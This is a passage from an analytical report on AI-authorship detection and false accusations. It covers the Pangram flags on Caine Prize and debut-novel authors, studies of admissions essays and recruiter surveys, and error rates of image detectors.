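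On Friday 9 October, someone contacted Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize, about an allegation that the story was AI-made. That Sunday, *The Atlantic* published Vara's "Yet Another Literary Prizewinner Seems to Be AI". Vara wrote that the narrator had "all the personality of a chatbot" and that Pangram had flagged the whole story except an excerpt from someone else's poem. In the BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026), Wakatama said she wished the magazine had investigated further before "tainting" the winner. Vara defended relying on the score, citing Pangram's internal research showing that its assessments were rarely wrong.

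Kundizeza replied on X, "For the avoidance of doubt, I wrote The Blue Fighter." He said the characters and setting came partly from his own life and the story had gone through normal editing. He answered the suggestion that it differed suspiciously from his earlier work by saying that writers don't work from a single template and can improve substantially in five years or more (Mutsaka, 2026, *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*).

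The Caine Prize opened a month-long review on the day the article appeared, led by its interim director, Susi Owusu. The reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and an independent digital forensics investigator analysed the metadata of his drafts. The prize reported that he had made four Word documents before submitting the story, representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing. He had started it in April 2025 and finished that June, after much communication with the poet whose work inspired it. The review found no evidence of generative AI, and the trustees confirmed the award on 11 November. They included no detector score in their findings, and said that detectors alone are not a reliable way to decide who wrote something.

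This is much better evidence than a denial. Kundizeza's drafts date from more than a year before Vara's article, so he did not produce them to answer it. But a Word file's metadata normally shows only when someone created and saved the file and how long it was open for editing. It doesn't show where the words came from, and a writer could spend hours retyping and revising a chatbot's text. The interviews and the exchange with the poet make that less likely, but only the reviewers know by how much.

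The flag is also hard to explain as random error. Random errors would affect scattered passages, but Pangram flagged nearly everything except the one passage by another writer. If the flag is a false positive, something consistent in Kundizeza's prose probably resembles AI writing. Using Pangram to scan other stories he wrote around the same time, with his consent, could test this.

In NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), *The Atlantic* defended its article by saying that the detector Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners fully human. This suggests that Pangram does not generally mistake African literary fiction for AI writing. But 25 stories only show that the false-positive rate for such work is probably below about 11%, and Pangram's developers may have used some of these well-known stories as human examples in training.

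Kundizeza called the outcome a "small measure of vindication". He told NPR that some people were still holding on to the Pangram score, and that anyone who disputes such a score comes across as "anti-tech".

### *Wild Horse Country*

In November, Sara O'Keefe of the literary agency Andrew Nurnberg Associates withdrew a debut love story by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens after a British publisher scanned the manuscript with Pangram and the result suggested it might be AI-generated. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026), a news item from a company that sells AI writing software, reports that the deals being unwound include a two-book offer from the German publisher Ullstein and offers from the Netherlands and Italy.

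Schmidt, who writes about publishing on Substack, reposted O'Keefe's letter to colleagues. O'Keefe had learned of the concern at nine that morning. Mertens had shown her eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans, but O'Keefe wrote that there was still "a significant question-mark" over the novel. She had asked Mertens about AI before taking her on, and Mertens had categorically denied using it. The agency's contract also prohibits its use.

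Mertens denies using AI and is taking legal advice. In The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026), she points to her drafts, handwritten notes and research. Schmidt asks why Pangram flagged the book when two other detectors did not. Those two results are only weak evidence in Mertens's favour unless we know which detectors they came from, because some label almost everything as human-written, including AI text. Nobody has published an examination of the drafts, so outsiders can't tell whether the flag was right.

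Writers with broadly similar evidence have had very different results:

| Writer | What raised the doubt | What the writer offered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazir | Readers' suspicions and a Pangram flag | An assurance that he used no AI | Kept his award and won the overall prize |
| Falade | Agency could not substantiate his account | Drafts, notes, dated messages | Agency withdrew the novel |
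| Kundizeza | Pangram flag in *The Atlantic* | Drafts, interviews, record of the story's development | Kept his award |
| Mertens | Publisher's Pangram scan | Eleven drafts, notebook, research | Agent withdrew the novel |

The outcomes may have depended more on who had to act than on the evidence. Both prizes had already announced their winners, so withdrawing an award would have meant publicly accusing someone. They had time to investigate, and wrongly clearing a writer would have damaged their reputation somewhat but lost them no sales. An agent vouches for a book to many publishers at once, and if she keeps selling one that turns out to be AI-made, they may stop trusting her other authors' books. She therefore has reason to withdraw a book on much less evidence than a prize would need, and nothing obliges her to hold a hearing first.

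### Who gets scanned

Outsiders choose which writers to scan, and the public hears mostly about the ones who are flagged. Articles mention prizewinners whom Pangram rated human only as a comparison with those it flagged. As more people scan more books, they will eventually wrongly accuse someone, even if the detector is very good.

If readers and journalists scanned 10,000 human-written stories and novels over a few years, Pangram's own figure of one error in 24,000 documents would imply about a one-in-three chance that at least one was falsely flagged as AI-written. If the error rate for literary fiction were one in 1,000, the expected number would be ten. Epoch AI's 165 fiction passages were too few to tell these two rates apart.

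A typical public flag may still be right, because people scan AI-written works too. But people reading about these cases would be unable to tell the wrongly flagged writers from the guilty ones, who would offer the same defence.

Chance can't easily explain the Commonwealth flags, however. If Pangram wrongly flagged one story in 1,000 and its errors were independent, three false flags among five winners would happen about once in 100 million prizes. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, reports that someone ran every winning story since 2012 through Pangram, without the writers' permission, and that it flagged only Nazir's and two others. If Pangram were reacting to a kind of prose the judges favour, it should have flagged earlier winners too. The remaining explanations are that at least some of the three used AI, or that a recent change in how people write has made Pangram's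 errors correlated. We can't tell from this evidence which explanation applies to which writer.

Readers suspected Nazir of using AI because of his metaphors and sentence patterns. A detector also measures how closely a text resembles AI prose, so the two agree partly because both depend on the same style. A reader's suspicion therefore adds less support to a detector's flag than it seems to, and a human who writes in that style could be both suspected and flagged.

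Many of the writers accused in 2026 are Black, and Wakatama told NPR that racism is at work. Kejera calls detectors biased against people who write non-standard English. Much of the evidence for this bias comes from the 2023 TOEFL study, and NPR notes that most later studies of Pangram found no false positives on non-native English writing. But a detector can be equally accurate for everyone and still produce more false accusations against one group if people scan that group's work more often. Suppose readers check one in ten prizewinners from Britain and every prizewinner from Africa. At the same error rate, an honest African winner is ten times as likely to be falsely flagged. *The Atlantic* avoided this problem within the Caine Prize by scanning all the earlier winners, but it can still arise when journalists choose which prizes to check.

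### The case for scanning

Editors who scan manuscripts have real AI submissions to worry about. Solarpunk Magazine removed two writers' stories from an issue after concluding that they were AI-made, then reissued it. In Fortune (2026), an author describes writing a memoir with AI as a joke and winning a 2026 IBPA Benjamin Franklin Award for it. The book also scored 9.5 out of 10 in Publishers Weekly's BookLife Prize, so judges evidently can't be relied on to notice AI writing.

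Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists awards to works with known or suspected AI use. Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award received 2,107 entries for its 2026 prize and counted 491 of them, about 23%, as partly AI-created. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI at some stage. One winner said AI had only invented the name of a fictional disease, while another had rewritten ChatGPT's prose. The award allows AI, so entrants had little reason to hide or avoid it, and the share of partly AI-created entries is probably lower at prizes that ban it.

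Without scanning, a publisher that bans AI has to rely on the writer's word. O'Keefe had a direct answer from Mertens and a clause in her contract, but she couldn't determine from either whether the Pangram result was right. A clause also doesn't prevent AI use by other people who work on a book. Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026) reports that Tor, a publisher of fantasy and science fiction, withdrew the cover of an Ilona Andrews novel after confirming that the art involved generative AI. Both the author's contract and the art contract banned its use, but Tor investigated only after two artists commented on Instagram.

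In the model of deterrence, a ban that nobody can check deters only people who would feel bad about lying. The novelist Coral Hart told the Guardian that she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, under 21 pen names, and advised other authors not to disclose their AI use. Amazon's self-publishing service requires authors to report AI content, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), which also reports the interview. A detector that catches even half of such books would give people more reason to obey the rule.

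Large penalties in publishing make scanning a stronger deterrent, but they also give honest writers more to fear. A novelist with a $2.4 million deal and a one-in-24,000 chance of losing it to a false flag has an expected loss of $100. If she thinks the chance is 1%, her expected loss is $24,000, and she might reasonably spend weeks protecting herself.

Scanning earlier could reduce the harm of a flag. If the Caine Prize had scanned its five or so shortlisted stories with the writers' consent, it could have questioned Kundizeza and examined his drafts before announcing a winner. He might still have had to spend a month defending his story, but in private. A publisher could likewise scan a manuscript and ask for drafts before the auction, when a doubt would not yet undo contracts in several countries.

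### New rules, new habits

Under the Caine Prize's 2027 rules, nobody may run an entry through an AI detector for the prize without the writer's agreement, Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026) reports. Publishers must make an AI declaration for every story they submit, and shortlisted writers must make one too. AI-generated text is ineligible even if the writer edits or rewrites it, and so are AI translations, but spelling and grammar tools are acceptable. The prize has promised guidance for judges and a published process for handling concerns.

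These rules should help the next accused winner, who will know how the prize will judge her and what evidence it will want. They can't prevent the accusation, because a journalist can scan her story without consent once a magazine has published it. The consent rule may also work less well than it sounds. If most honest writers agree to a scan, the prize may start to suspect those who refuse, including some who do so on principle or because they distrust detectors.

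The distinction between grammar tools and rewriting tools will also cause trouble, because the same software now often does both jobs. Karr and colleagues' polished abstracts show that a detector can flag a human draft after AI has smoothed its sentences. A publisher that signs a declaration for a story also has to vouch for the author and any freelance editor, as well as itself. In the *Shy Girl* case, the author had to answer for something she says an editor did.

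Other institutions and authors have made smaller changes. *The New York Times* banned freelancers from using AI as a collaborative editor. Ilona Andrews plans to request the project files for all commissioned art, which would show each painting's layers and stages. The Authors Guild, the main professional body for published writers in the United States, warns against accusing a writer on a detector's result alone, because "even the best are not always accurate". Under that advice, a scan could still be a reason to examine a manuscript more closely, as long as someone then does so.

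The cases give writers a strong reason to keep their drafts. Falade, Mertens, Aruparayil and Kundizeza all pointed to their records, and Kundizeza's helped him keep the prize. Alex Kirshner, in Slate, describes writers who go further, scanning their own work and rewriting sentences until they pass. These accounts don't show how many writers do this.

Self-scanning is easier for novelists than for students, because an author can test a manuscript on Pangram, the same tool that readers and publishers will use. She may find she had nothing to worry about, and if Pangram flags a passage, rewriting it by hand might help. But an author who did use AI can run the same test and rewrite until she passes, so a clean scan becomes less informative as self-scanning spreads.

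A writer who checks her manuscript when she submits it cannot know whether a later version of the detector will flag it when it is published or translated, or when it wins a prize. Kundizeza finished "The Blue Fighter" in June 2025, sixteen months before Vara reported that a detector had flagged it.

Some writers give up trying to prove that they didn't use AI. Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian novelist, denied using it, but the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary award, investigated and dropped his first novel from its longlist. He also faced plagiarism claims. By 19 October he had stopped compiling evidence that he wrote the book without AI, as his publisher confirmed in Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026). In November, the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition, citing undisclosed use of generative AI.

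## How do job and university applicants respond to being screened for AI?

A university or employer that suspects an applicant of using AI usually rejects her without saying why, so she never gets to show her drafts and may not know that anyone doubted her. Applicants have to guess how much AI use would hurt them and how likely an honest application is to look machine-written. The best data on how applicants respond comes from a university that banned AI but never checked for it.

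### A signed promise and no checks

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel analysed 7,462 applications to a competitive public policy master's programme in the United States between 2020 and 2025. Applicants wrote at least five essays of 250 to 500 words and signed a statement that they had received no prohibited help with writing or translation. From 2023 the statement also ruled out using generative AI. The admissions office ran no detector and had no system for finding or punishing violations.

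The researchers ran the essays through GPTZero afterwards and counted an essay as AI-written only if GPTZero classified it that way with high confidence. In the three cycles before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT, this method wrongly flagged an average of 0.8% of applicants. The share of applicants with at least one flagged essay then rose by about 20 percentage points a year, reaching 56% in 2025. The share who broke the rule is probably higher, because detectors miss some AI text and the count leaves out essays that AI only partly wrote.

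Among international applicants the figure was 69%, against 39% for domestic ones. The researchers found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often, so bias against second-language English probably doesn't explain the gap. AI also helped international applicants more. By 2025 their essays had improved in grammar, style and clarity by about twice as much as those of domestic applicants, and in the model of deterrence people with more to gain are harder to deter. AI use hardly varied with test scores, so it was not limited to weak applicants.

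Most applicants in 2025 broke their signed promise not to use AI. We don't know how many more would have used it without the promise, because the study has no comparable programme that didn't ask for one. The result is consistent with Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues' study of online exams, in which an honour code had no significant effect on cheating.

### How well admissions officers spot AI

The office used no detection software, but its staff still suspected that some essays were AI-written. To measure these suspicions, Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to read up to 100 essays from 2023 and 2024, all answering the same question. GPTZero had classed half the essays as AI-written and half as human, and the researchers matched the two halves so that the applicants had similar records. The officers used six-point scales to rate each essay's quality and, separately, its likely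 authorship, from "very likely human" to "very likely AI".

The officers' AUC (called AUROC in the comparison of detectors) was 0.70, meaning that, given one AI essay and one human essay, they would rank the two correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual officers differed a lot, and one rated nearly every essay "moderately likely human".

An AUC of 0.70 allows a lot of false suspicion. GPTZero's label matched the officers' judgement for 67.8% of the essays they placed on the AI side of the scale and 70.4% of those they placed on the human side. Since the essays were split evenly, these figures imply that the officers suspected about 71% of the AI essays and about 33% of the human ones.

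The suspicions would be right less often in a real applicant pool, because fewer essays would be AI-written. If one essay in five were AI-written, then out of every 1,000 essays, officers with these rates would suspect 143 of the 200 AI essays and 267 of the 800 human ones. About 35% of their suspicions would be correct.

The 33% figure may overstate the officers' errors. The scale had no midpoint, so officers with no opinion had to lean one way, and rating an essay "somewhat likely AI" is much weaker than accusing the applicant. GPTZero also determined which essays counted as human, so if it missed some AI essays, the officers were right to suspect a few of the "human" ones. Even so, their error rate is far above that of a good commercial detector.

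Officers gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected were written by AI. Isley and colleagues compared essays that a language model had scored as equally good, from applicants with similar backgrounds. An officer's rating fell by about 0.11 points on the six-point scale for each step towards "very likely AI", so moving from "moderately likely human" to "moderately likely AI" would lower it by about a third of a point. Whether GPTZero had classed the essay as AI-written made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for the officer's suspicion. An honest applicant whose essay reads like a chatbot's therefore seems to lose as much as someone who used one.

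The causation in that result may partly run the other way. The officers judged authorship and quality at the same sitting, so an officer who disliked an essay may have been more likely to attribute it to AI. The language model's quality scores don't rule this out, because they may not reflect whatever the officer disliked. A stronger test would show different officers the same essay, labelled at random for each officer as written by AI or by a person.

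### Did AI essays lower the chance of admission?

In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission, but most of that gap reflects other differences between the applicants. Isley and colleagues could check this unusually well because they had everything the admissions officers had seen, including transcripts, test scores, résumés and recommendation letters. They used language models to turn these documents into about 400 variables per applicant.

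They then used double machine learning. One model predicted from the variables how many AI-written essays each applicant would submit, and another predicted her chance of admission. The researchers compared both predictions with what happened. Suppose the models predict that an applicant will submit one AI-written essay and have a 30% chance of admission, but she submits three. If each extra AI-written essay lowers her chance by 1.5 percentage points, her actual chance is 27%. The researchers looked for this pattern across thousands of applicants, always making predictions for people the models were not trained on.

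| Comparison | Lower chance of admission per AI essay | For a typical AI user, with 2.32 such essays |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 7.7 points | 17.9 points |
| Adjusted for the applicant's record | 1.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Adjusted for the record and essay quality | 2.6 points | 6.0 points |

The penalty grows from 1.5 to 2.6 points when the researchers adjust for essay quality, because AI tends to improve essays. The 1.5-point figure combines the benefit of better writing with the harm from suspicion. The 2.6-point figure compares people whose essays are equally good, so it comes closer to measuring the harm from suspicion alone. But applicants who needed AI to write as well as others did unaided may also differ from them in ways not captured by the variables. The 1.5-point figure is the safer estimate of how AI use affected an applicant's chances overall.

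Neither figure rules out confounders, which are differences between AI users and other applicants that also affect admission but don't appear in the data. For example, an applicant who sees the programme as a fallback might use AI to save time and also write vaguely about why she wants to come, and officers might reject her for the vagueness. Adjusting for the applicant's record removed four-fifths of the original gap, so unmeasured differences could plausibly explain part of what was left. The estimate for 2023 alone was not statistically significant. Detectors also supplied the labels, so applicants whose AI use went undetected count as non-users, and the results are about AI writing that a detector can recognise.

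The estimates also leave out any harm that suspicion did to honest applicants. They compare AI users with non-users, but officers suspected some non-users too. If suspicion lowered both groups' chances, the estimated penalty reflects only the difference between the groups.

If the penalty is real, using AI did not, on average, help applicants get admitted. They had no way of knowing this, so the penalty could not have deterred them from using AI. The office never announced a penalty and probably didn't know it was imposing one, since it had not told its staff to mark down AI essays. After seeing the results, the programme overhauled its admissions process for 2025, but Isley and colleagues did not study decisions from that year.

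### What recruiters believe they have done

Much of the news coverage of AI suspicion in hiring goes back to surveys by Greenhouse, which sells recruiting software. In November 2026, the headline of a TechRadar article, *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (Cawley, 2026), reported that 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they thought were AI. The survey covered 1,347 people who recruit or hire staff in Australia, Germany, Ireland, the UK and the US. Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) reports that 90% of employers *believed* they had turned away real candidates over applications they suspected of being fake or AI-generated, and that 34% said they often screened out legitimate candidates this way. *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*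 (Kitson, 2026) puts the figure at 89% among the 500 respondents in the UK and Ireland.

The 90% is the share of recruiters who think they have rejected a real candidate by mistake, not an error rate. A recruiter who thinks it happened once in five years counts as much as one who does it daily. Recruiters also can't know whom they rejected by mistake, because they seldom look into an application after rejecting it. A "real" candidate here means a person rather than a bot or an invented identity, and that person may have had AI write every line of the application. Rejecting such a candidate is not a false positive in the sense used here, though the employer may still regret it.

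Greenhouse also gains from the finding. HR Brew's *Greenhouse sets sights on AI interviewing as next TA game changer* (2026) describes its May 2026 deal for Ezra, a start-up that conducts interviews with a voice AI. Greenhouse now sells the resulting product as a replacement for screening résumés, and tells customers: "The resume was your filter. AI turned it into noise" (Greenhouse, 2026). Its chief executive, Daniel Chait, used the November survey to argue that every applicant should get an AI interview. This doesn't make the figures false, but the company had a strong incentive to ask questions that would make written applications look hopeless.

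Chait mentions in passing that only three in 100 applications reach an interview, which may be the more useful number for applicants. Most rejected applicants would have been rejected anyway, so a false suspicion on any one application makes little difference to the average applicant. The harm adds up because she sends the same prose everywhere. If she applies for 100 jobs and a quarter of employers take her writing for a chatbot's, she loses 0.75 of the three interviews she could have expected, and nobody tells her why. Employers also lose little from each mistake because they have plenty of other applicants, so they have little reason to check.

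### Software or guesswork?

An earlier Greenhouse survey, which covered more than 4,100 job seekers, recruiters and hiring managers according to Greenhouse's *An AI trust crisis*, asked directly about detection software. UNLEASH's *Greenhouse*, a trade-press article on the 2025 findings, reports that 61% of hiring managers in the United States and 59% in the UK, Ireland and Germany used software to detect AI in applications.

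The sample of hiring managers is much smaller than the headline total. The American edition of Greenhouse's *The 2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026), which appears to draw on the same survey, had 446 hiring managers, and Greenhouse lists 373 for the European countries. Sampling error is therefore four to five percentage points either way, so the two percentages are too close to show a real difference.

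About four in ten hiring managers, then, don't use detection software, so any of them who suspect an applicant of using AI are relying on their own judgement. The figures don't show how the rest use it. Some may reject everyone the software flags, while others may ignore its results. The figures also don't identify the software, which matters because some detectors flag almost no human writing and others flag most of it. Résumés are also difficult to check because they are made up of short fragments, and Jabarian and Imas found that even good detectors made more mistakes on passages of under 50 words.

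HRO Today's *Is AI taking the personality out of recruitment* reports a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers by Resume Genius, a résumé-writing service. In it, 77% said many résumés appeared to be AI-generated, and 80% said they could tell when AI had written one. The survey did not test whether they could. The admissions officers who took a test, on essays longer than most cover letters, suspected AI in about a third of the human-written ones.

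Some evidence doesn't depend on style. In Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026), Tom Hyde, who runs Greenhouse's sales in the Asia-Pacific region, described a customer in Melbourne who had shortlisted 12 people to be chief marketing officer. Six had sent cover letters, and all six letters shared at least one identical paragraph. Six applicants are very unlikely to have written the same paragraph independently, though they may have copied it from the same template. A recruiter who compares applications in this way is much less likely to accuse an honest writer than one who judges whether a letter sounds like ChatGPT.

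In a 2024 working paper, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott found that people assessing applications at a non-governmental organisation penalised cover letters that appeared to have been written with ChatGPT's help, although nobody had told them to look for AI use or penalise it. The admissions officers seem to have behaved the same way.

### Rewriting an application to look human

Applicants seem to have realised that sounding like AI is a risk. Another TechRadar headline, from Cawley's (2026) *Neither side thinks hiring is working*, described Gen Z job seekers rewriting their CVs for fear of sounding like AI, and added that they weren't alone. The closest figure comes from Greenhouse's 2026 survey of 2,832 job seekers. Human Resources Director reports that 51% of its 302 Australian respondents, aged 18 to 64, had rewritten an application so it wouldn't appear AI-generated. That figure doesn't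 show whether young applicants do this more than older ones.

The 51% of Australian respondents who rewrote an application include both people who were hiding AI use and people who were protecting honest work. Since 84% of respondents had used AI somewhere in their job search, only 16% had not. Even if all of that 16% rewrote an application, the other 35% of respondents who rewrote one must have used AI. At least two-thirds of the rewriters therefore used AI somewhere in their job search.

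These applicants were not necessarily cheating. Someone may use a chatbot to find vacancies but write her cover letter herself, then worry that it sounds artificial. Many employers also have no rule against AI help, so a candidate who lets AI polish her letter and then roughens it up may have broken no rule. She is only trying to avoid putting off the reader. The students who used humanizers on essays they had written themselves faced much the same problem, though they also had to fear a formal accusation.

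Applicants also use tactics unrelated to hiding AI use. In the same survey, 62% of American respondents had tried to get past screening software, the programs that sort applications before anyone reads them. Of those, 40% (about a quarter of all American respondents) had added skills or keywords they didn't have, and a third (about a fifth of all American respondents) had inserted hidden text addressed to an AI reviewer. Kitson reports that a quarter of employers in the UK and Ireland had come across hidden text in résumés.

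Fear of automated screening can also change honest applications. HR Dive reports a survey of 1,001 American job seekers by the jobs site Monster, in which 77% worried that software would reject their résumé before a person saw it. Almost half now used résumés longer than one page, which Monster attributes to growing concern about such software. The applicants were guessing what would get past the software, just as students guess that em dashes set off detectors. But they were worried about missing keywords, so the survey is only an analogy for what AI detection might do.

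An applicant who responds to both keyword-matching software and AI detectors can end up working against herself. She has reason to repeat phrases from the job advertisement to match its keywords, but a chatbot asked to tailor her résumé would do the same. A recruiter who sees the advertisement's wording in hundreds of applications may conclude that AI wrote all of them.

### From the written application to the interview

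Employers can avoid judging who wrote a cover letter by relying on it less. Among UK and Irish employers, 90% had changed their hiring process because of fake or AI-generated applications, and 49% of those had added another interview with a person. An interview tests much of what the letter was meant to show, whoever wrote it. But interviews take staff time, so few applicants get one.

AI interviews are cheaper, and 52% of employers in the five countries said they already used them. Candidates can still be falsely suspected, though. According to HR Brew, Ezra's interviewer is also meant to detect answers that are overly scripted or AI-generated. A nervous candidate who has rehearsed her answers may sound scripted too, and she won't have a version history to offer as evidence.

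When Greenhouse asked job seekers what they would do if an employer initially offered no conversation with a person, 36% preferred a written application only, 27% chose an AI-led interview and 10% said they would withdraw. Polinsky and Shavell warn about this last response, in which people leave an activity because of how it is policed. But the candidates were objecting to an AI interviewer, and the question didn't mention detection.

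### What happens when an AI does the grading

Many employers now screen applicants for AI use and also use AI to screen them, and the two practices are easy to confuse. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) tested how people respond to an AI grader. The experiment does not test AI detection, because participants could paste in text freely and the researchers mentioned a detector only after the work was finished.

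In a November 2024 experiment, 208 Americans on Prolific were paid to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of daily life. Of these, 103 were told that a graduate student would grade their captions, and 105 that ChatGPT would. A caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. Bonuses were equally common under both graders, so expecting a lenient grader gave participants no reason to put in less effort. Afterwards, ChatGPT and three graduate students each graded the captions from both groups.

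| | Told a person would grade | Told ChatGPT would grade |
|---|---|---|
| Average caption length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions containing pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from graduate students, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote more in less time. Graduate student graders gave these captions slightly higher marks, but they tended to reward length. When Almog and colleagues compared captions of the same length, both kinds of grader rated the ones written for ChatGPT 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations lower.

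The researchers treat pasting as a sign that someone used an outside tool such as a chatbot. Pasting nearly doubled, rising by 9.7 percentage points, among participants who expected an AI grader. Pasting doesn't explain the lower quality, since captions with pasted text tended to get better marks from the graduate students. The increase also depends on fairly few people. Twenty-six participants pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions, and they made nearly three-quarters of the pasted captions in the experiment. Ten more people pasting every time in the group that expected an AI grader would produce a gap of about 9.7 points.

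Almog and colleagues suggest that people expect a human reader to think less of AI text. Participants also said a high mark would make them happier from a person (4.41 out of 5) than from ChatGPT (4.09), so those writing for a person may simply have cared more.

This suggests that applicants may change their work depending on who they expect to judge it. Employers who switch to AI graders to save money might receive more AI-written material. The saving is tempting, since grading every caption cost $11.67 with ChatGPT and $6,480 with the graduate students. But the experiment doesn't show whether a detector would push people towards AI or away from it, because a detector gives people a reason to avoid AI text and ChatGPT as a grader gave them none. Captions worth a dollar each are also a poor guide to how people behave when a job or a university place is at stake.

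At the end of the study, the researchers asked the 208 participants whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT, and 13 said yes. They then offered $1 to anyone who correctly predicted whether detection software would label any of their captions as AI-generated. Twenty-nine people predicted that it would, including 13 who had never pasted any text. Almog and colleagues count these 13 as extra AI users whom their record of pasting had missed, for example because they retyped ChatGPT's wording. But someone who had written every caption herself and expected a false positive would have made the same prediction.

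## What happens to artists and photographers whose real pictures are labelled as AI?

Visual artists have faced false accusations of AI use for longer than novelists have, and they often have better evidence to defend themselves. Drawing programs keep the sketch, line work and colour on separate layers, so the working file can show how the artist built the picture. But artists and photographers also post their work on social media platforms that check it automatically and add public AI labels.

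### How people check a picture

Many image detectors, like Pangram's text detector, are trained classifiers. They pick up statistical patterns in the pixels. Others test how well an image generator can rebuild the picture. A research tool called DIRE uses a diffusion model, a kind of AI that makes pictures by removing noise step by step. DIRE turns the picture into noise, has the model reconstruct it and measures what changed. An AI picture tends to come back almost intact because it already resembles what the model produces, while a real one loses detail (Thakur, Li and Stamp, 2026, *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*).

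Websites often shrink and compress pictures, which removes some of the fine detail that detectors rely on, whereas an essay keeps its wording when a student pastes it into a website. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a combination of five detectors misclassified 106 of 2,000 images, and the misclassified images were typically more compressed than the rest.

A platform can also read provenance metadata, information attached to a file about how it was made and edited. C2PA is an open standard for tamper-evident provenance records, and IPTC is an older set of standard photo tags, one of which can mark a picture as AI-generated. Reading metadata doesn't require guessing from pixels, but a file can easily lose it. Finally, many accusations come from people who look at a picture and notice an extra finger or a necklace that stops halfway.

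### How often human work gets flagged

Image detectors vary far more than the leading text detectors. *Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024) tested early tools on 280 works by 53 artists. In spring 2026 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tried five current tools on 15 real press photos of the Iran war (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). Thakur and colleagues trained five detectors on art. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) tested twelve research detectors on ordinary phone photos from the web.

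| Test | Human-made pictures | Share flagged as AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues, 2024 | 280 artworks | Hive 0%, Optic 24%, Illuminarty 67% |
| Blachez and colleagues, 2026 | 15 news photos | Hive and Sightengine 0%, AI or Not 7%, ZeroGPT 20%, ScamAI 40% |
| Thakur and colleagues, 2026 | Artworks | About 0.2% to 8.2%, depending on the detector |
| von Stryk and Keuper, 2026 | 9,115 phone photos | 17% to 91%, depending on the detector |

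NewsGuard's sample is too small to show that any tool is safe. A detector that correctly labels all 15 real photos could still wrongly flag up to about 18% of real photos in general. Hive got all 15 right, but it rated a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, apparently because someone had slightly blurred the background. Social media users cited the score as proof that he was dead. Sightengine also flagged none of the real photos, but it caught only five of the 15 photos that NewsGuard had used AI to falsify.

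The 17% to 91% range is high in large part because of how von Stryk and Keuper set the thresholds. They chose the point at which each detector made both kinds of error equally often on a recent mixture of real and AI pictures. The best of the twelve had an AUROC of only 0.624 on that mixture, and a detector that weak flags roughly four in ten of the real pictures at such a threshold. When the researchers set thresholds on pictures from older generators, a detector called UnivFD flagged 0.2% of the phone photos instead of 39%, but it would then have caught almost no recent AI images. The figures therefore describe academic tools that can barely tell real pictures from recent AI ones, and they are weak evidence about Hive.

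Von Stryk and Keuper also tested an argument from *Deepfakes* (2025), a position paper, that phones now rely so heavily on computation to produce photos that detectors will mistake them for AI images. They found that false flags did not generally increase with heavier processing, and for four detectors the rate fell. But only 212 of the roughly 676,000 photos they could date by phone model came from phones released in 2021 or later. Nobody has run a test this large on the phones people buy now.

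People mistake human art for AI more often than a good detector does. Ha and colleagues found that ordinary internet users labelled 41% of human artworks as AI-made, compared with 24% for 3,803 professional artists and 21% for 13 artists with experience of spotting AI. The experts looked for mistakes as signs of AI, but some were the artist's own. In a painting of a moonlit bedroom, for example, a window latch didn't quite line up with its shadow because the artist had been careless.

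Photographs are no easier to judge. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people recognised real photos as real 74% of the time, with rates for individual photos ranging from 28% to 92%. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports an overall accuracy of 54% on deliberately difficult examples.

People can also come to believe that a real picture is AI because someone tells them so. In May 2026 an X user posted a genuine Monet, said that AI had made it and asked why it was worse than a real one. The post got 7 million views, and many people believed the claim, according to Creative Bloq's *How an 'AI' Monet painting fooled 7M people* (2026).

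### Accused by eye

Around the start of 2023, the moderators of r/Art, a Reddit forum with 22 million members, banned the illustrator Ben Moran for posting what they took to be AI art. Artnet News reports that the picture was a commissioned book cover. Moran, the lead artist at Kart Studio, had reworked a colleague's draft in Photoshop, and the job took about a month. Moran offered proof on Twitter, and told Artnet News that the responses hurt more than the comparison with AI.

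Similar accusations have continued, often against artists whose work AI companies have used to train their models. Bleeding Cool reports that the comic artist Artgerm is regularly accused because image generators imitate his style. In 2024 another artist complained that people were repeating a "detection site" verdict as fact (quoted in Willison, 2024).

People seem to have wrongly judged the pictures in two more recent cases that PhotoWorkout's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* blames on detectors. Contest judges rejected an Australian photographer's iPhone picture because it looked "a little AI-ish", and a forum removed a scan of black-and-white film after enough members decided it was AI. A better detector might have helped these photographers.

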